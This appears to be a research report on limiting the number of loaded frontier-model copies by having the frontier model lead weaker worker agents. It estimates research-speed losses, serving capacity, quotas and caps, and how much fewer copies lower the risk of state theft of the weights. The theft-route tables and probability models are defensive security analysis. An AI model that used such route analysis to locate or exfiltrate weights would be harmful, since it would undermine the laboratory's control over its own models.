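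Spending provides another check on the estimated loss. If a company divides its budget well, a 1% change in an input changes research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. If agents account for 10% of research spending, making them 1.52 times slower would reduce research effort by about 4%. At 30% of spending, the reduction would be about 12%. These figures are close to what the speed model gives for *a* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.3. The loss would probably grow at a laboratory whose spending on agents is growing quickly.

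Reported productivity gains also give a rough upper limit on the loss for a laboratory that stops using its frontier model entirely, even to direct the work. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive when its best model was about 16 points above the one released with the first version of Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would mean a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A laboratory that did everything with a model four points weaker would then lose about 29% of its productivity. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they expect research output to change less than productivity on individual tasks.

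### Whether coding results carry over to research

All of these estimates take *k* and *r* from ordinary software tasks, and the values for research could be very different. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports the closest test of delegation on machine-learning work. It used MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions in which an agent prepares data, trains models and submits predictions. The agent earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants. Each agent had 24 hours and one chip.

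On 14 of these competitions, a single agent running on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 won medals in 55.7% of its runs. When Brilliantov and colleagues let it start background helpers and encouraged it to use them, the rate fell to 45.2%. The 95% intervals (48% to 63% and 38% to 55%) overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. If the drop is real, *r* is 0.81. Because the time was fixed, *k* is 1, and the loss is about 10% at *a* = 0.5. The helpers ran on the same model as the lead agent, so this loss would come from dividing the work, not from using weaker workers. A laboratory that used weaker models would have to add any loss from their weakness.

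Extra agents found better solutions, but the agents' own validation scores did not reliably identify the best ones. With three independent agents on one machine, the best submission beat 71.8% of human entrants on average, up from 69.3% for a single agent. The submission selected by validation score beat only 67.8%, up from 66.5%, and that figure fell to 58.9% when the three agents could also message each other. Choosing among finished results could therefore be a good use of a scarce frontier model, provided its choices are better than those based on the agents' scores.

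An earlier system, by contrast, seems to show that teams are much better. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, in which an orchestrator directs specialists that read a paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce 20 published papers from scratch, AiScientist running on GLM-5 scored 33.7, while the best simpler agent on the same model scored 22.6. AiScientist also outscored GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding harness, which scored 29.5, and it cost $12 per paper compared with $33 for GPT-5.5.

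The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared AiScientist mostly with older or simpler agents. Brilliantov and colleagues compared AiScientist and three other elaborate systems with one well-equipped agent, using the same model, time and hardware. The single agent did at least as well with every strong model they tried. They did not repeat PaperBench, so a team might still have an advantage at reproducing papers. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate systems did slightly better than the single agent, though within the margin of error. That would make sense if weaker models need more structure, and it suggests that a laboratory should give its workers a more detailed procedure than it gives its frontier model.

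AiScientist's shared files are also worth copying. Its agents use them to store plans, experiment records and diagnoses of failures, and each new specialist reads the relevant files before it starts. Without them, the medal rate on an easier version of MLE-bench fell by 32 points, and the PaperBench score fell by 6. Such records would be even more important to a laboratory that replaces its workers often and wants its lead to read little.

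Neither study combined a strong lead with weaker workers, so the values of *k* and *r* for this arrangement on machine-learning tasks remain unknown. Both studies also used tasks with a clear target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used tasks without one. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a prediction model have changed. Claude had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

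The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews, repairs to crashed machines and hundreds of experiments, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The problem was the agents' judgment. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and when other AI systems reviewed their work and found serious flaws, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They lost track of instructions about page limits and exploration time, and each used less than half of its budget for running models. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different harness, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

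These results come from five runs, two of them pilots, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models may also have better judgment. If the pattern holds, though, the coding results probably apply to the engineering part of research, which workers would take over, but they are little evidence of how well a model chooses what to study and when to give up. On a question that the frontier model can't answer alone either, *r* is undefined (zero divided by zero), and progress depends on the people directing the work.

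Delegation could still make such failures worse, since the lead would often have to judge an idea from a worker's report alone. Hard debugging is another doubtful area. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

How much this matters depends on how much of a laboratory's work is open-ended research and how much is improving a known metric. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows this split for frontier AI development. If most of the work is improving known metrics, the estimates from coding are a reasonable starting point.

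### A trial that a laboratory could run

A laboratory could replace most of these guesses with measurements by giving the same research tasks to three groups of agents. The first group would use the frontier model for everything, and the second would use it only to lead or advise the workers. The third, for the second comparison, would have the same cap on frontier use as the second group but no workers. All three should get the same instructions about saving steps and the same compute for experiments, and none should see another's results. The capped groups should share a realistically small number of replicas, so that their times include any wait for the frontier model.

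Graders should not know which group produced a result. Where hidden tests exist, the laboratory can use them for grading. Otherwise, it can remove model names and helpers' reports, put every result in the same format, and ask the graders afterward to guess which group produced each one. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

A large slowdown is easy to detect. If the ratio of two groups' times on the same task typically varies by a factor of two around its average, about 20 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a 52% slowdown. The laboratory should measure the total time to an accepted result, including time spent on failed attempts, because this gives *k* / *r* directly.

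Small changes in the success rate are much harder to detect. Suppose the frontier model alone solves 58% of the tasks and the team solves 53%. If each group gets different tasks, the number needed per group is about

7.85 × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.05² ≈ 1,550

for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The factor 7.85 comes from those two percentages, and the terms in parentheses measure how much results vary from task to task.

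Giving both groups the same tasks removes much of that variation. Tasks that both groups solve or both fail don't affect the difference between them, so only tasks with different outcomes add noise. If *D* is the share of such tasks, the laboratory needs about 7.85 × *D* / 0.05² tasks. In Liu's small comparison, *D* was 10%, which would reduce the number to about 310. At 20%, it would be about 630. If one group's success on a task didn't help predict the other's, *D* would be close to 50%, and pairing wouldn't reduce the number of tasks needed.

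The same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so *D* stays above zero even for two identical systems. Running each task several times and comparing the averages reduces this noise. Brilliantov and colleagues compared systems task by task in this way and found that their single agent won significantly more medals than several systems with a fixed search procedure.

Unreliable grading further increases the number of tasks needed. If graders misjudge 10% of the outcomes at random, a true difference of five points looks like four, and the laboratory needs at least 1.56 times as many tasks. Judging research can be much less reliable than that. Kirgis and colleagues report that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, so having several graders judge each result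 would help.

A laboratory might reasonably settle for less precision, because in the speed model, with *k* = 1.52 and *a* = 0.5, a fall from 58% to 53% raises the loss only from 21% to 25%. Detecting a ten-point fall instead of a five-point one would take about a quarter as many tasks.

A large laboratory can easily find a few hundred short engineering tasks, but not a few hundred projects that take weeks. For the longer projects, it could follow the method of Kirgis and colleagues, using its own recently finished, unpublished projects and having the researchers who did them grade the papers. AI would write both groups' papers, so the graders' attitude to AI would be less likely to favor either group. With 20 projects, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more in the paired scores, so it could reveal serious damage to judgment but not measure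 the damage precisely.

Neither part of the trial would catch false results that every grader had accepted. A few weeks later, the laboratory could have someone rerun a random sample from each group with separately written code to look for them. If the team with workers had let through noticeably more false results, the laboratory could estimate how much later work each one had wasted and add that time to the loss.

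## Estimating how many frontier copies remain

If a laboratory cuts its researchers' use of the frontier model by two thirds, it can probably unload about two thirds of the replicas that serve them. The total number of frontier copies falls by a smaller fraction, because training, testing and customers also need replicas. It may not fall at all if the laboratory uses the freed replicas for more research.

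### How one replica serves many agents

A frontier model is too large for a single chip, so a laboratory splits its weights across a group of chips that work together as one replica. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, has about 1.6 trillion weights, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra's *AgentX* (2026). At half a byte each, they take up 800 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of an Nvidia GB300 chip. In models of this kind, most of the weights belong to blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. The laboratory can put different experts on different chips and send each token's intermediate results to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

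A replica handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it reads the input and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, using the cache for each new token.

A model reads thousands of tokens at once, so a single long request can keep the chips busy. During writing, the chips have to fetch weights from memory again for every new token, about 21 gigabytes each time for GLM-5, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Batching lets many requests share the fetched weights, though imperfectly, because different tokens need different experts. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) estimates that fully using a chip during writing takes tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests.

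Caching is especially important for agents because they resend their whole history at every step. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. If the replica still has the cache from the previous step, it only needs to process the new text, which made coding agents up to 11.1 times faster in *EfficientAgent* (2026). But the cache has to be on the machine that receives the request. In Microsoft's production systems, *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 89% of the context could be reused when an agent's next call went to the same installation of a model, compared with 29% when it went to a different one in the same region. A laboratory should therefore try to keep each agent on one replica throughout a task.

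A single serving system may contain several copies of the model. Many companies now process inputs and generate outputs on separate groups of chips, which *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls the industry standard. Each group needs a complete copy of the weights, as *ExpertPlex* (2026) points out. Separating them keeps long inputs from interrupting other agents' output and lets the company expand either group independently, as DeepSeek does in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the separation produces 10.3% more output per chip on coding-agent sessions.

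*ISER-MoE* (2026) tested four such layouts of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a rack of GB300 chips, using recorded coding sessions.

| Reading groups | Writing group | Chips | Copies of the weights | Requests at once | Requests per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 chips | 16 chips | 56 | 6 | 2,626 | 438 |
| 3 of 8 chips | 16 chips | 40 | 4 | 1,152 | 288 |
| 2 of 8 chips | 32 chips | 48 | 3 | 736 | 245 |
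| 1 of 8 chips | 32 chips | 40 | 2 | 388 | 194 |

The two-copy layout has a third as many copies as the six-copy layout but handles only a seventh as many requests, presumably with faster responses. Groups can also be much larger. *ExpertPlex* cites a DeepSeek-V3 system with 32 reading chips and 320 writing chips, which would be two copies spread over 352 chips. A laboratory could reduce its number of complete copies just by making the groups larger, so it should also record how many chips hold any part of the weights.

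### What published systems achieve

In early 2025, DeepSeek released unusually detailed figures for its service. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each server had eight H800 chips and wrote 14,800 tokens per second. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the service wrote 168 billion tokens in one day, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each request. The service used 227 servers on average, so it wrote about 8,600 tokens per second per server, counting the servers that only read and the quieter hours.

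Outside engineers reached similar or higher speeds with DeepSeek's models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each server of eight H100 chips generated 22,300 tokens per second. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, report 2,200 tokens per second per H200 chip, or 17,600 for eight.

So 10,000 written tokens per second is a reasonable round figure for a replica that takes up about one server. It is lower than most of these results because LMSYS tested inputs of only 2,000 tokens, far shorter than a coding agent's, and because a frontier model may be larger. Quilici and colleagues believe that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 are about the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and doesn't fit on a server with eight B200 chips.

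Some published throughput figures, such as those that follow Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, include text that the system only retrieved from its cache. If each request has 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, a system rated at a million total tokens per second would write fewer than 5,000 of them per second.

Throughput also depends on how fast each agent needs its answers. In one setup that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A laboratory that sped up its leads tenfold to recover lost research speed could therefore need about 30 times as many chips for the same work.

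### The formula and a worked example

The number of replicas needed is

replicas = peak tokens per second demanded / (tokens per second per replica × utilization)

rounded up. Utilization is the share of full capacity that the laboratory plans to use at its busiest time. The rest covers sudden bursts, uneven loads and repairs. A laboratory can't simply add a replica when a burst arrives, because loading the weights and finishing requests already in progress takes a long time, as *DualScale* (2026) notes. It also needs a minimum number for redundancy, which might be one replica and a spare. If reading and writing run separately, a spare for each brings that minimum to four copies.

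All the inputs in the following example are assumptions. Suppose 30,000 agents are running, as on Anthropic's internal platform in August 2026, and at the busiest time they write 25 tokens per second on average. With 10,000 tokens per second per replica and 60% utilization, the laboratory needs

30,000 × 25 / (10,000 × 0.6) = 125 replicas

Each replica then serves 240 agents. The table applies the frontier shares from Gu and Lin's long coding tasks, assuming that load falls as much as cost did.

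| How research runs | Frontier share | Frontier replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model does everything | 100% | 125 |
| Frontier model does everything, with better instructions | 60% | 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 leads weaker workers | 69% | 87 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol leads weaker workers | 33% | 42 |

Better instructions alone remove 50 of the 83 replicas cut in going from 125 to 42. Only the other 33 depend on weaker workers. The 69% for Opus 5.5 also includes the effect of the instructions, which Gu and Lin did not test separately with that model.

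Other published results suggest that 125 is the right order of magnitude, at least on recent chips. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 coding sessions at once on one copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, spread over eight B300 chips. At 60% utilization, 30,000 agents would need 131 such copies. With the layouts in *ISER-MoE*, they would need between 115 and 258 copies if every agent always had a request in progress.

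Older chips would require far more copies. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 system served 57.5 agents per chip in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, while the older H200 served 1.4. If each copy took up eight H200 chips, 30,000 agents would need almost 4,500 copies. NVIDIA is comparing its own products, and another layout might suit the H200 better, but the choice of chips can affect the number of copies more than the division of labor does.

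The weakest assumption is probably how fast agents write. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second while the model was writing their answers, but research agents spend much of their time waiting for tools and experiments. In Microsoft's Deep Research service, Arya and colleagues found that models were running for only 5.6% of the time that the system would have to keep the sessions' caches. If agents averaged 5 tokens per second instead of 25, the laboratory would need 25 replicas when the frontier model did everything and nine at a frontier share of 33%. An error in any of the four inputs changes every row of the table by the same factor, so the percentage reduction stays about the same until the laboratory approaches its minimum.

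### Limits other than writing speed

The formula also applies to reading. Even with 95% of its input cached, the median coding request has 4,400 new tokens to read and 413 to write, or about 11 read for each one written. A server in LMSYS's system could read 52,300 tokens per second, so each writing server would need four or five reading servers. This estimate is rough, because medians aren't averages and LMSYS used short inputs, but it is similar to the five reading groups for one writing group in the largest layout above. If the 125 replicas in the example did only the writing, the total number of copies could be several times higher.

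Delegation removes some of this reading from the frontier replicas. A new helper has nothing in the cache, so a replica must read its whole first request, and many helpers may start at once, creating a burst of reading. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* identifies these bursts as a cause of slow first responses. If the helpers run on a worker model, the worker's chips handle the bursts instead.

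Memory can also limit how many agents a replica serves. The B300 system that Quilici and colleagues tested had room for about 43 million cached tokens, or 112,000 for each of its 384 sessions. A B200 system had room for 22 million. When it ran 196 sessions, only 73% of its input was in the chips' memory, and it retrieved nearly 20% from the server's ordinary memory.

A lead writes nothing while it waits for its workers, but its cache still takes up memory. Delegation may therefore reduce the memory a laboratory needs by less than it reduces the amount its leads write. The laboratory can move waiting leads' caches to ordinary memory, or delete them after a while and recompute them when needed. When Arya and colleagues simulated deleting caches after an idle hour, peak memory use fell by a factor of 3.6, while the share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.07% to 4.53%.

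### Why a share of cost is only a rough guide

The replica counts above assume that the frontier model's workload falls by the same proportion as its bill. But the bill combines several kinds of work, and their prices may not be proportional to the chip time they take. Providers charge little for cached input, and nearly all of the frontier model's input on Gu and Lin's coding tasks was cached.

On the long coding tasks, frontier calls fell from 176.1 to 46.6 per task, or 26% of the original number, while cost fell to 33%. If load followed the number of calls rather than cost, 34 replicas would be enough instead of 42. However, each remaining call cost about a quarter more than before, which suggests that the lead wrote or read more per call. On the search questions, calls fell to 51% and cost fell to 41%, so neither measure is always lower.

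The next table uses invented token counts that roughly match the measured costs of a long coding task.

| Frontier model's work per task | Working alone | Leading workers | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached reading | 10 million tokens, $1.00 | 2 million tokens, $0.20 | 20% |
| New reading | 150,000 tokens, $0.30 | 75,000 tokens, $0.15 | 50% |
| Writing | 80,000 tokens, $0.80 | 35,000 tokens, $0.35 | 44% |
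| Total cost | $2.10 | $0.70 | 33% |

Cached reading falls most in this example, and probably would in practice, because the lead takes fewer steps. If writing determines how many replicas the laboratory needs, the correct share is 44%, which leaves 55 replicas instead of 42. *CacheWise* (2026) found that, before caching, coding agents read about 21 times as much per written token as chatbots do, so the error is likely to be larger for agents.

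A laboratory can log what its own replicas do, so it doesn't have to rely on prices. For every frontier request, it should record the new tokens read, the tokens written and how long the cache stayed in memory. It can then calculate how many replicas it needs to supply the chip time at the busiest hour and how many it needs to hold the caches, and use the larger number.

### Frontier copies outside the research workforce

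Weaker models can't replace the frontier model in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has to make its own attempts at the training tasks. A large run may need many copies to generate those attempts, and the laboratory regularly sends them updated weights. The chips that calculate the updates hold at least one more copy.

Evaluations also require the frontier model itself. A laboratory can't find out whether that model can carry out a cyberattack by testing a weaker one. The laboratory also tests checkpoints of the next model during training. Once a checkpoint outperforms the current frontier model, the laboratory should count that checkpoint's replicas as frontier copies too.

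Distilling the frontier model into weaker workers requires some additional copies, although the earlier estimate was at most about two on average. A company that sells access to its frontier model may need many more to serve customers.

If we also assume that these other uses take up 200 replicas, the total falls from 325 to 242, or by about 26%, even though the research workforce uses 66% fewer. The next table shows how this reduction changes with the number of replicas in other uses.

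| Replicas for other uses | Total before | Total with workers (33%) | Reduction with workers | Reduction from instructions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 42 | 66% | 40% |
| 50 | 175 | 92 | 47% | 29% |
| 200 | 325 | 242 | 26% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1,125 | 1,042 | 7% | 4% |

A company that runs 1,000 replicas for customers would remove more copies by cutting that number by a tenth than by reorganizing its research. For a company that uses the model only internally, the most important unknown is probably the size of its reinforcement learning runs.

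Some of these uses can share replicas with research. Evaluations and distillation use the same finished weights as the leads, so they can run on research replicas when those are less busy. At 60% utilization, 42 replicas have spare capacity equal to about 17 replicas, which could cover distillation and a good deal of evaluation without another copy. These jobs would have to pause when leads need the capacity. Reinforcement learning is harder to run this way because its weights keep changing and loading them takes time.

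### How the reduction can disappear

Using the frontier model less per task doesn't by itself reduce the number of copies running. If each task needs a third as much of the frontier model, the laboratory can keep all 125 copies running and do three times as many tasks. Economists call this a rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels part or all of the saving.

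The little direct evidence from AI laboratories suggests that they quickly find other uses for idle chips. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek ran its service on up to 278 servers at peak times and moved some of them to research and training at night. Those chips may not keep the same weights loaded, so this shows demand for chips more than for copies of a model. In the coding experiments by Samway and colleagues, the lead's own use stayed roughly level after it got helpers, because it used them to get more done. Laboratories usually have more ideas than they can test, so a strong rebound is likely.

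Growth can also cancel the reduction. If the number of agents doubled every six months, a laboratory with a frontier share of 33% would be back at 125 replicas in less than ten months. That is still fewer than if it had used the frontier model for everything, but no fewer than when it started. To make the reduction last, a laboratory has to limit the number of replicas directly.

### A cap, a queue and a quota

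The laboratory can cap the number of loaded copies. In the example, the cap might be 242 plus a few spares. It should cover spares, idle replicas, separate reading groups and every use outside research, or people could get around it by relabeling a research replica as an evaluation replica. The cap works best if the software that loads the weights blocks any copy over the limit. Someone outside the research teams should approve exceptions, and each exception should have an end date.

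Once the cap is in place, some requests will have to wait. Putting more agents on a replica increases its total output but slows each of them down, as Artificial Analysis notes, so it is better to limit how many tasks are in progress and queue the rest. A task that hasn't started needs no cache, whereas a half-finished one takes up memory or has to be read again. Among running tasks, the laboratory can prioritize requests that are holding up many workers or an expensive experiment. Evaluations and distillation can go last, unless a safety decision depends on a test result.

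Under a quota, each team gets a share of the capacity and has to choose which problems to give the frontier model. In the example, 42 replicas at 60% utilization generate about 21.8 billion tokens a day. If the laboratory keeps a fifth in reserve for urgent work and divides the rest equally among 100 teams, each team gets about 174 million tokens a day. The quota should be measured in chip time instead of calls, because a team could otherwise fit a whole day's questions into one call with an enormous input. Reviews of important results should probably come from the reserve, so that teams don't skip them to save quota for other work.

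Long waits may mean that the cap is too low or that leads are doing work they should delegate. Frontier use per accepted result helps to tell these apart. If it is rising, the laboratory should look at the leads' instructions and at how often work comes back from review. If it is steady, there is more research to do, and the laboratory has to choose between a longer queue and a higher cap. A falling rate of cache reuse suggests that too many tasks are running at once or that requests are going to the wrong replicas.

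If teams renew exceptions every month, or the number of "evaluation" replicas grows while the number of evaluations does not, the real limit on copies is higher than the official one. If many teams use up their quota early in the week, the laboratory should check whether they are accepting results without review for the rest of the week. A rush of trivial requests just before the quota resets suggests that some teams have more quota than they need.

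The cap can also push researchers toward stronger worker models. If the frontier model is hard to get, they may ask for a distilled model that is almost as good and run it on hundreds of replicas. The number of frontier copies would stay under the cap, but the number of copies worth stealing would rise. The laboratory should therefore list strong workers in the same inventory and cap their number separately.

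## Judging whether fewer copies make theft harder

Cutting the number of frontier replicas from 125 to 42 removes about two thirds of the places where a thief could find the weights loaded. The risk of theft doesn't fall in proportion, because the thief needs only one copy and some ways of getting it work equally well however many replicas there are. How much the cut helps depends on which routes a capable attacker would use.

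### Which routes depend on the number of copies

Some methods of stealing the weights have more opportunities to succeed when there are more copies. Every machine that holds the weights eventually breaks down, and the technician who repairs it could attach a device or remove a part. Spreading copies across more buildings gives an attacker more doors, guards and network connections to target. Loading the weights onto another group of chips usually sends them across a network, where an attacker might intercept them. A bigger fleet also needs more administrators, and a foreign intelligence service can try to bribe or blackmail any of them.

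Common methods of attack can give access to every copy at once. Copies of one model usually run the same software on the same kind of chip, so a flaw in either exposes them all. RAND mentions LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program read other programs' data from a graphics chip's memory. A forged or stolen credential can also give access to every copy. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders used forged login tokens to access victims' resources in Microsoft's cloud.

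| Route | What the risk grows with | Effect of running fewer replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering during repairs | Machines and repair visits | Falls roughly in proportion |
| Intercepting a transfer | How often the laboratory loads the weights | Probably falls |
| Breaking into a building | Sites | Falls only if sites close |
| Finding a forgotten backup | Stored copies | None |
| A flaw in the shared software or chips | Nothing that varies with copies | None |
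| A stolen key or forged login | Nothing that varies with copies | None |
| An insider who may copy the weights | People with that permission | Little |

### A simple model of theft

Let *c* be the chance that a particular attacker steals the weights by a common route within a year. Let *p* be the chance that the attacker steals any one copy by a route specific to that copy, and let *n* be the number of copies. The attacker fails only if every route fails, so if the routes are independent, the chance of theft is

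*P* = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to have good estimates of *c* and *p*, so the values here are only illustrative. With *c* at 10% and *p* at 0.05%, the chance of theft is 15.5% for 125 copies, 11.9% for 42 and 10.1% for two. Going from 125 copies to 42 removes just under a quarter of the risk, and no further cut can bring it below 10%.

Weaker workers account for less than half of that improvement. Better instructions alone would leave 75 replicas, for which the modeled risk is 13.3%, so the workers lower the risk by only another 1.4 percentage points. A thief could also steal the model from replicas used for other purposes. When the 200 assumed earlier for those uses are included, the risk falls only from 23.5% to 20.3%.

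The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| *c* | *p* | 125 copies | 42 copies | 2 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 15.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 51.9% | 27.1% | 10.9% |

As a rough rule, the number of copies matters when *n* × *p* is at least comparable to *c*. As the second row shows, a laboratory that has closed most of the common routes can more than halve its remaining risk by cutting its copies from 125 to 42, while a laboratory with poor central security gains almost nothing from the same cut.

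The attacker here is a state, for which *c* may well be high. State services keep stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found, and they can recruit insiders. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, the third row is closest to the truth and the arrangement does little for security.

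### Why replicas in one hall are not independent

The formula treats each replica as a separate target. With *p* at 0.05%, it gives a 6.1% chance that at least one of the routes specific to 125 replicas succeeds. But if the replicas share a hall, a door and technicians, an attacker who can reach one can often reach the others. In the extreme case, reaching one would mean reaching them all, and the chance would be 0.05% whether there were 125 replicas or 42. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of removing replicas from a hall that stays open.

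Closing buildings may do more. To include them, let *s* be the chance that the attacker steals a copy by breaching one building, and let *k* be the number of buildings:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*k*(1 − *p*)^*n*

The table keeps *c* at 10% and assumes that *s* is 1% and *p* is 0.01%, where *p* now covers only what is specific to a single replica.

| | 125 copies | 42 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Four buildings | 14.6% | 13.9% |
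| One building | 12.0% | 11.3% |

On these assumptions, moving all 125 replicas into one building lowers the risk by 2.6 points, while removing 83 of them without closing a building lowers it by 0.7. A laboratory that runs fewer replicas but keeps them spread over the same buildings may therefore miss most of the benefit.

### Forgotten copies and people with access

The formula uses the same *p* for every copy, but in practice some copies are much easier to steal than others. RAND lists stealing "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate way of attacking a company. These include backups, files left over from training, and temporary copies that a researcher made and forgot. In RAND's examples, which come from other industries, attackers got Uber user data through backups kept outside the company's live systems, and a thief took a laptop with personal records of 17.5 million American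 veterans and military personnel.

If a forgotten checkpoint on a research server has a 5% chance of being stolen, it adds as much risk as 103 well-guarded replicas. A laboratory with 42 replicas and one such file would have a 16.3% chance of losing the weights, which is higher than the chance for a laboratory with 125 replicas and no stray file. Finding and deleting stray copies takes far less work than reorganizing research, so it should come first.

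At SL3, RAND would let employees make new copies only with approval from several people, including a senior executive. It would let 20 people make copies, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code against them through a channel that limits how much data comes out. The experts disagreed about such numbers. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of authorized people, for instance to the low tens. Others called a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks narrower interfaces can ease the conflict, because they let people use the weights without being able to copy them.

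Running fewer copies of the strongest model requires fewer technicians and operators, but not obviously fewer of the researchers who fine-tune it or study its internal workings, who most need direct access. If the same 20 people can copy the weights before and after the number of copies is cut, the risk that one of them is dishonest and steals the weights is unchanged.

### The case for a threshold

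In the analysis so far, removing each copy reduces the risk of theft a little. Keeping fewer copies could help much more if a small fleet could be protected in ways that a large one can't. For example, a laboratory might fit 42 copies into one hardened building with a few vetted staff and a single narrow connection to the outside. That would reduce the risk shared by all the copies as well as the risk to each one.

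Suppose such a building has room for 60 replicas, and moving into it lowers *c* from 10% to 3% and *p* from 0.05% to 0.01%. The laboratory with 42 replicas moves in and its risk falls to 3.4%, while the laboratory with 125 doesn't fit and its risk stays at 15.5%. The arrangement then lowers the risk by 12 percentage points instead of 3.6. If the building had room for 125 replicas, the larger fleet could move in too. Its risk would be 4.2%, and the arrangement would lower the risk by less than one point. The larger benefit therefore depends on whether a real limit lies between the two fleet sizes.

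Floor space probably doesn't set that limit. If each replica runs on one server with eight chips, 42 replicas use 336 chips and 125 use 1,000, and either fleet would fit in an ordinary data hall. Using separate groups of chips for reading could make both fleets several times larger, but they would still fit. Space would matter more on older chips, where the same work might need thousands of copies.

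Staffing and construction are more plausible limits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of a site meant to withstand attacks by a leading state. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security engineers from the leading laboratories. The site is designed to resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its hardened areas have no windows, no wireless devices and no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, and they are shielded to stop radio signals from leaking out. Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

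Every repair is expensive under such rules. If each server needed hands-on work twice a year, 125 servers would need a visit about every day and a half, and 42 would need one about every four days. The operator of the smaller fleet could use a smaller cleared team, or wait and repair several machines in one visit. The savings grow gradually as the fleet shrinks, so strong protection is cheaper for a small fleet but still possible for a large one.

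The published guidance only partly supports the threshold argument. Thiergart and colleagues put systems that handle the weights into "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave has to be in a single building, but a company may have several enclaves. RAND's SL4 also allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, and a setup can range from one device to a whole data center. Both sets of guidance place limits on buildings, people and outgoing data, but neither sets a fixed maximum number of copies.

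One of RAND's designs for SL5 assumes a large fleet. It would seal the weights inside tamperproof devices that can run or fine-tune the model but can't output the weights, and a company serving a model widely would need many of them. RAND knew of no working version in 2024, but if someone builds such devices, a laboratory could protect a large fleet well, and the threshold argument would be much weaker.

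For the threshold argument to hold, the laboratory would also have to protect all its other copies equally well. Training is the hardest case because a frontier run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, which by the end hold weights as valuable as any replica's. Thiergart and colleagues place training inside the enclaves, along with everything else that touches the weights. If a laboratory hardens a small building for its research replicas but trains the next model in an ordinary data center, a thief would probably target the data center instead. The laboratory would have to harden the training site too, which might then have room for the full 125 replicas.

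Putting everything in one building also makes the laboratory more vulnerable to sabotage. Thiergart (2025) argues in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that rival states will have growing reasons to sabotage each other's AI as it takes over more research. An attacker who can't steal the weights might still cut the building's power or damage its machines. The laboratory would need a backup somewhere else, which is another stored copy to guard, although it can keep that copy encrypted and offline, with the key split among several people.

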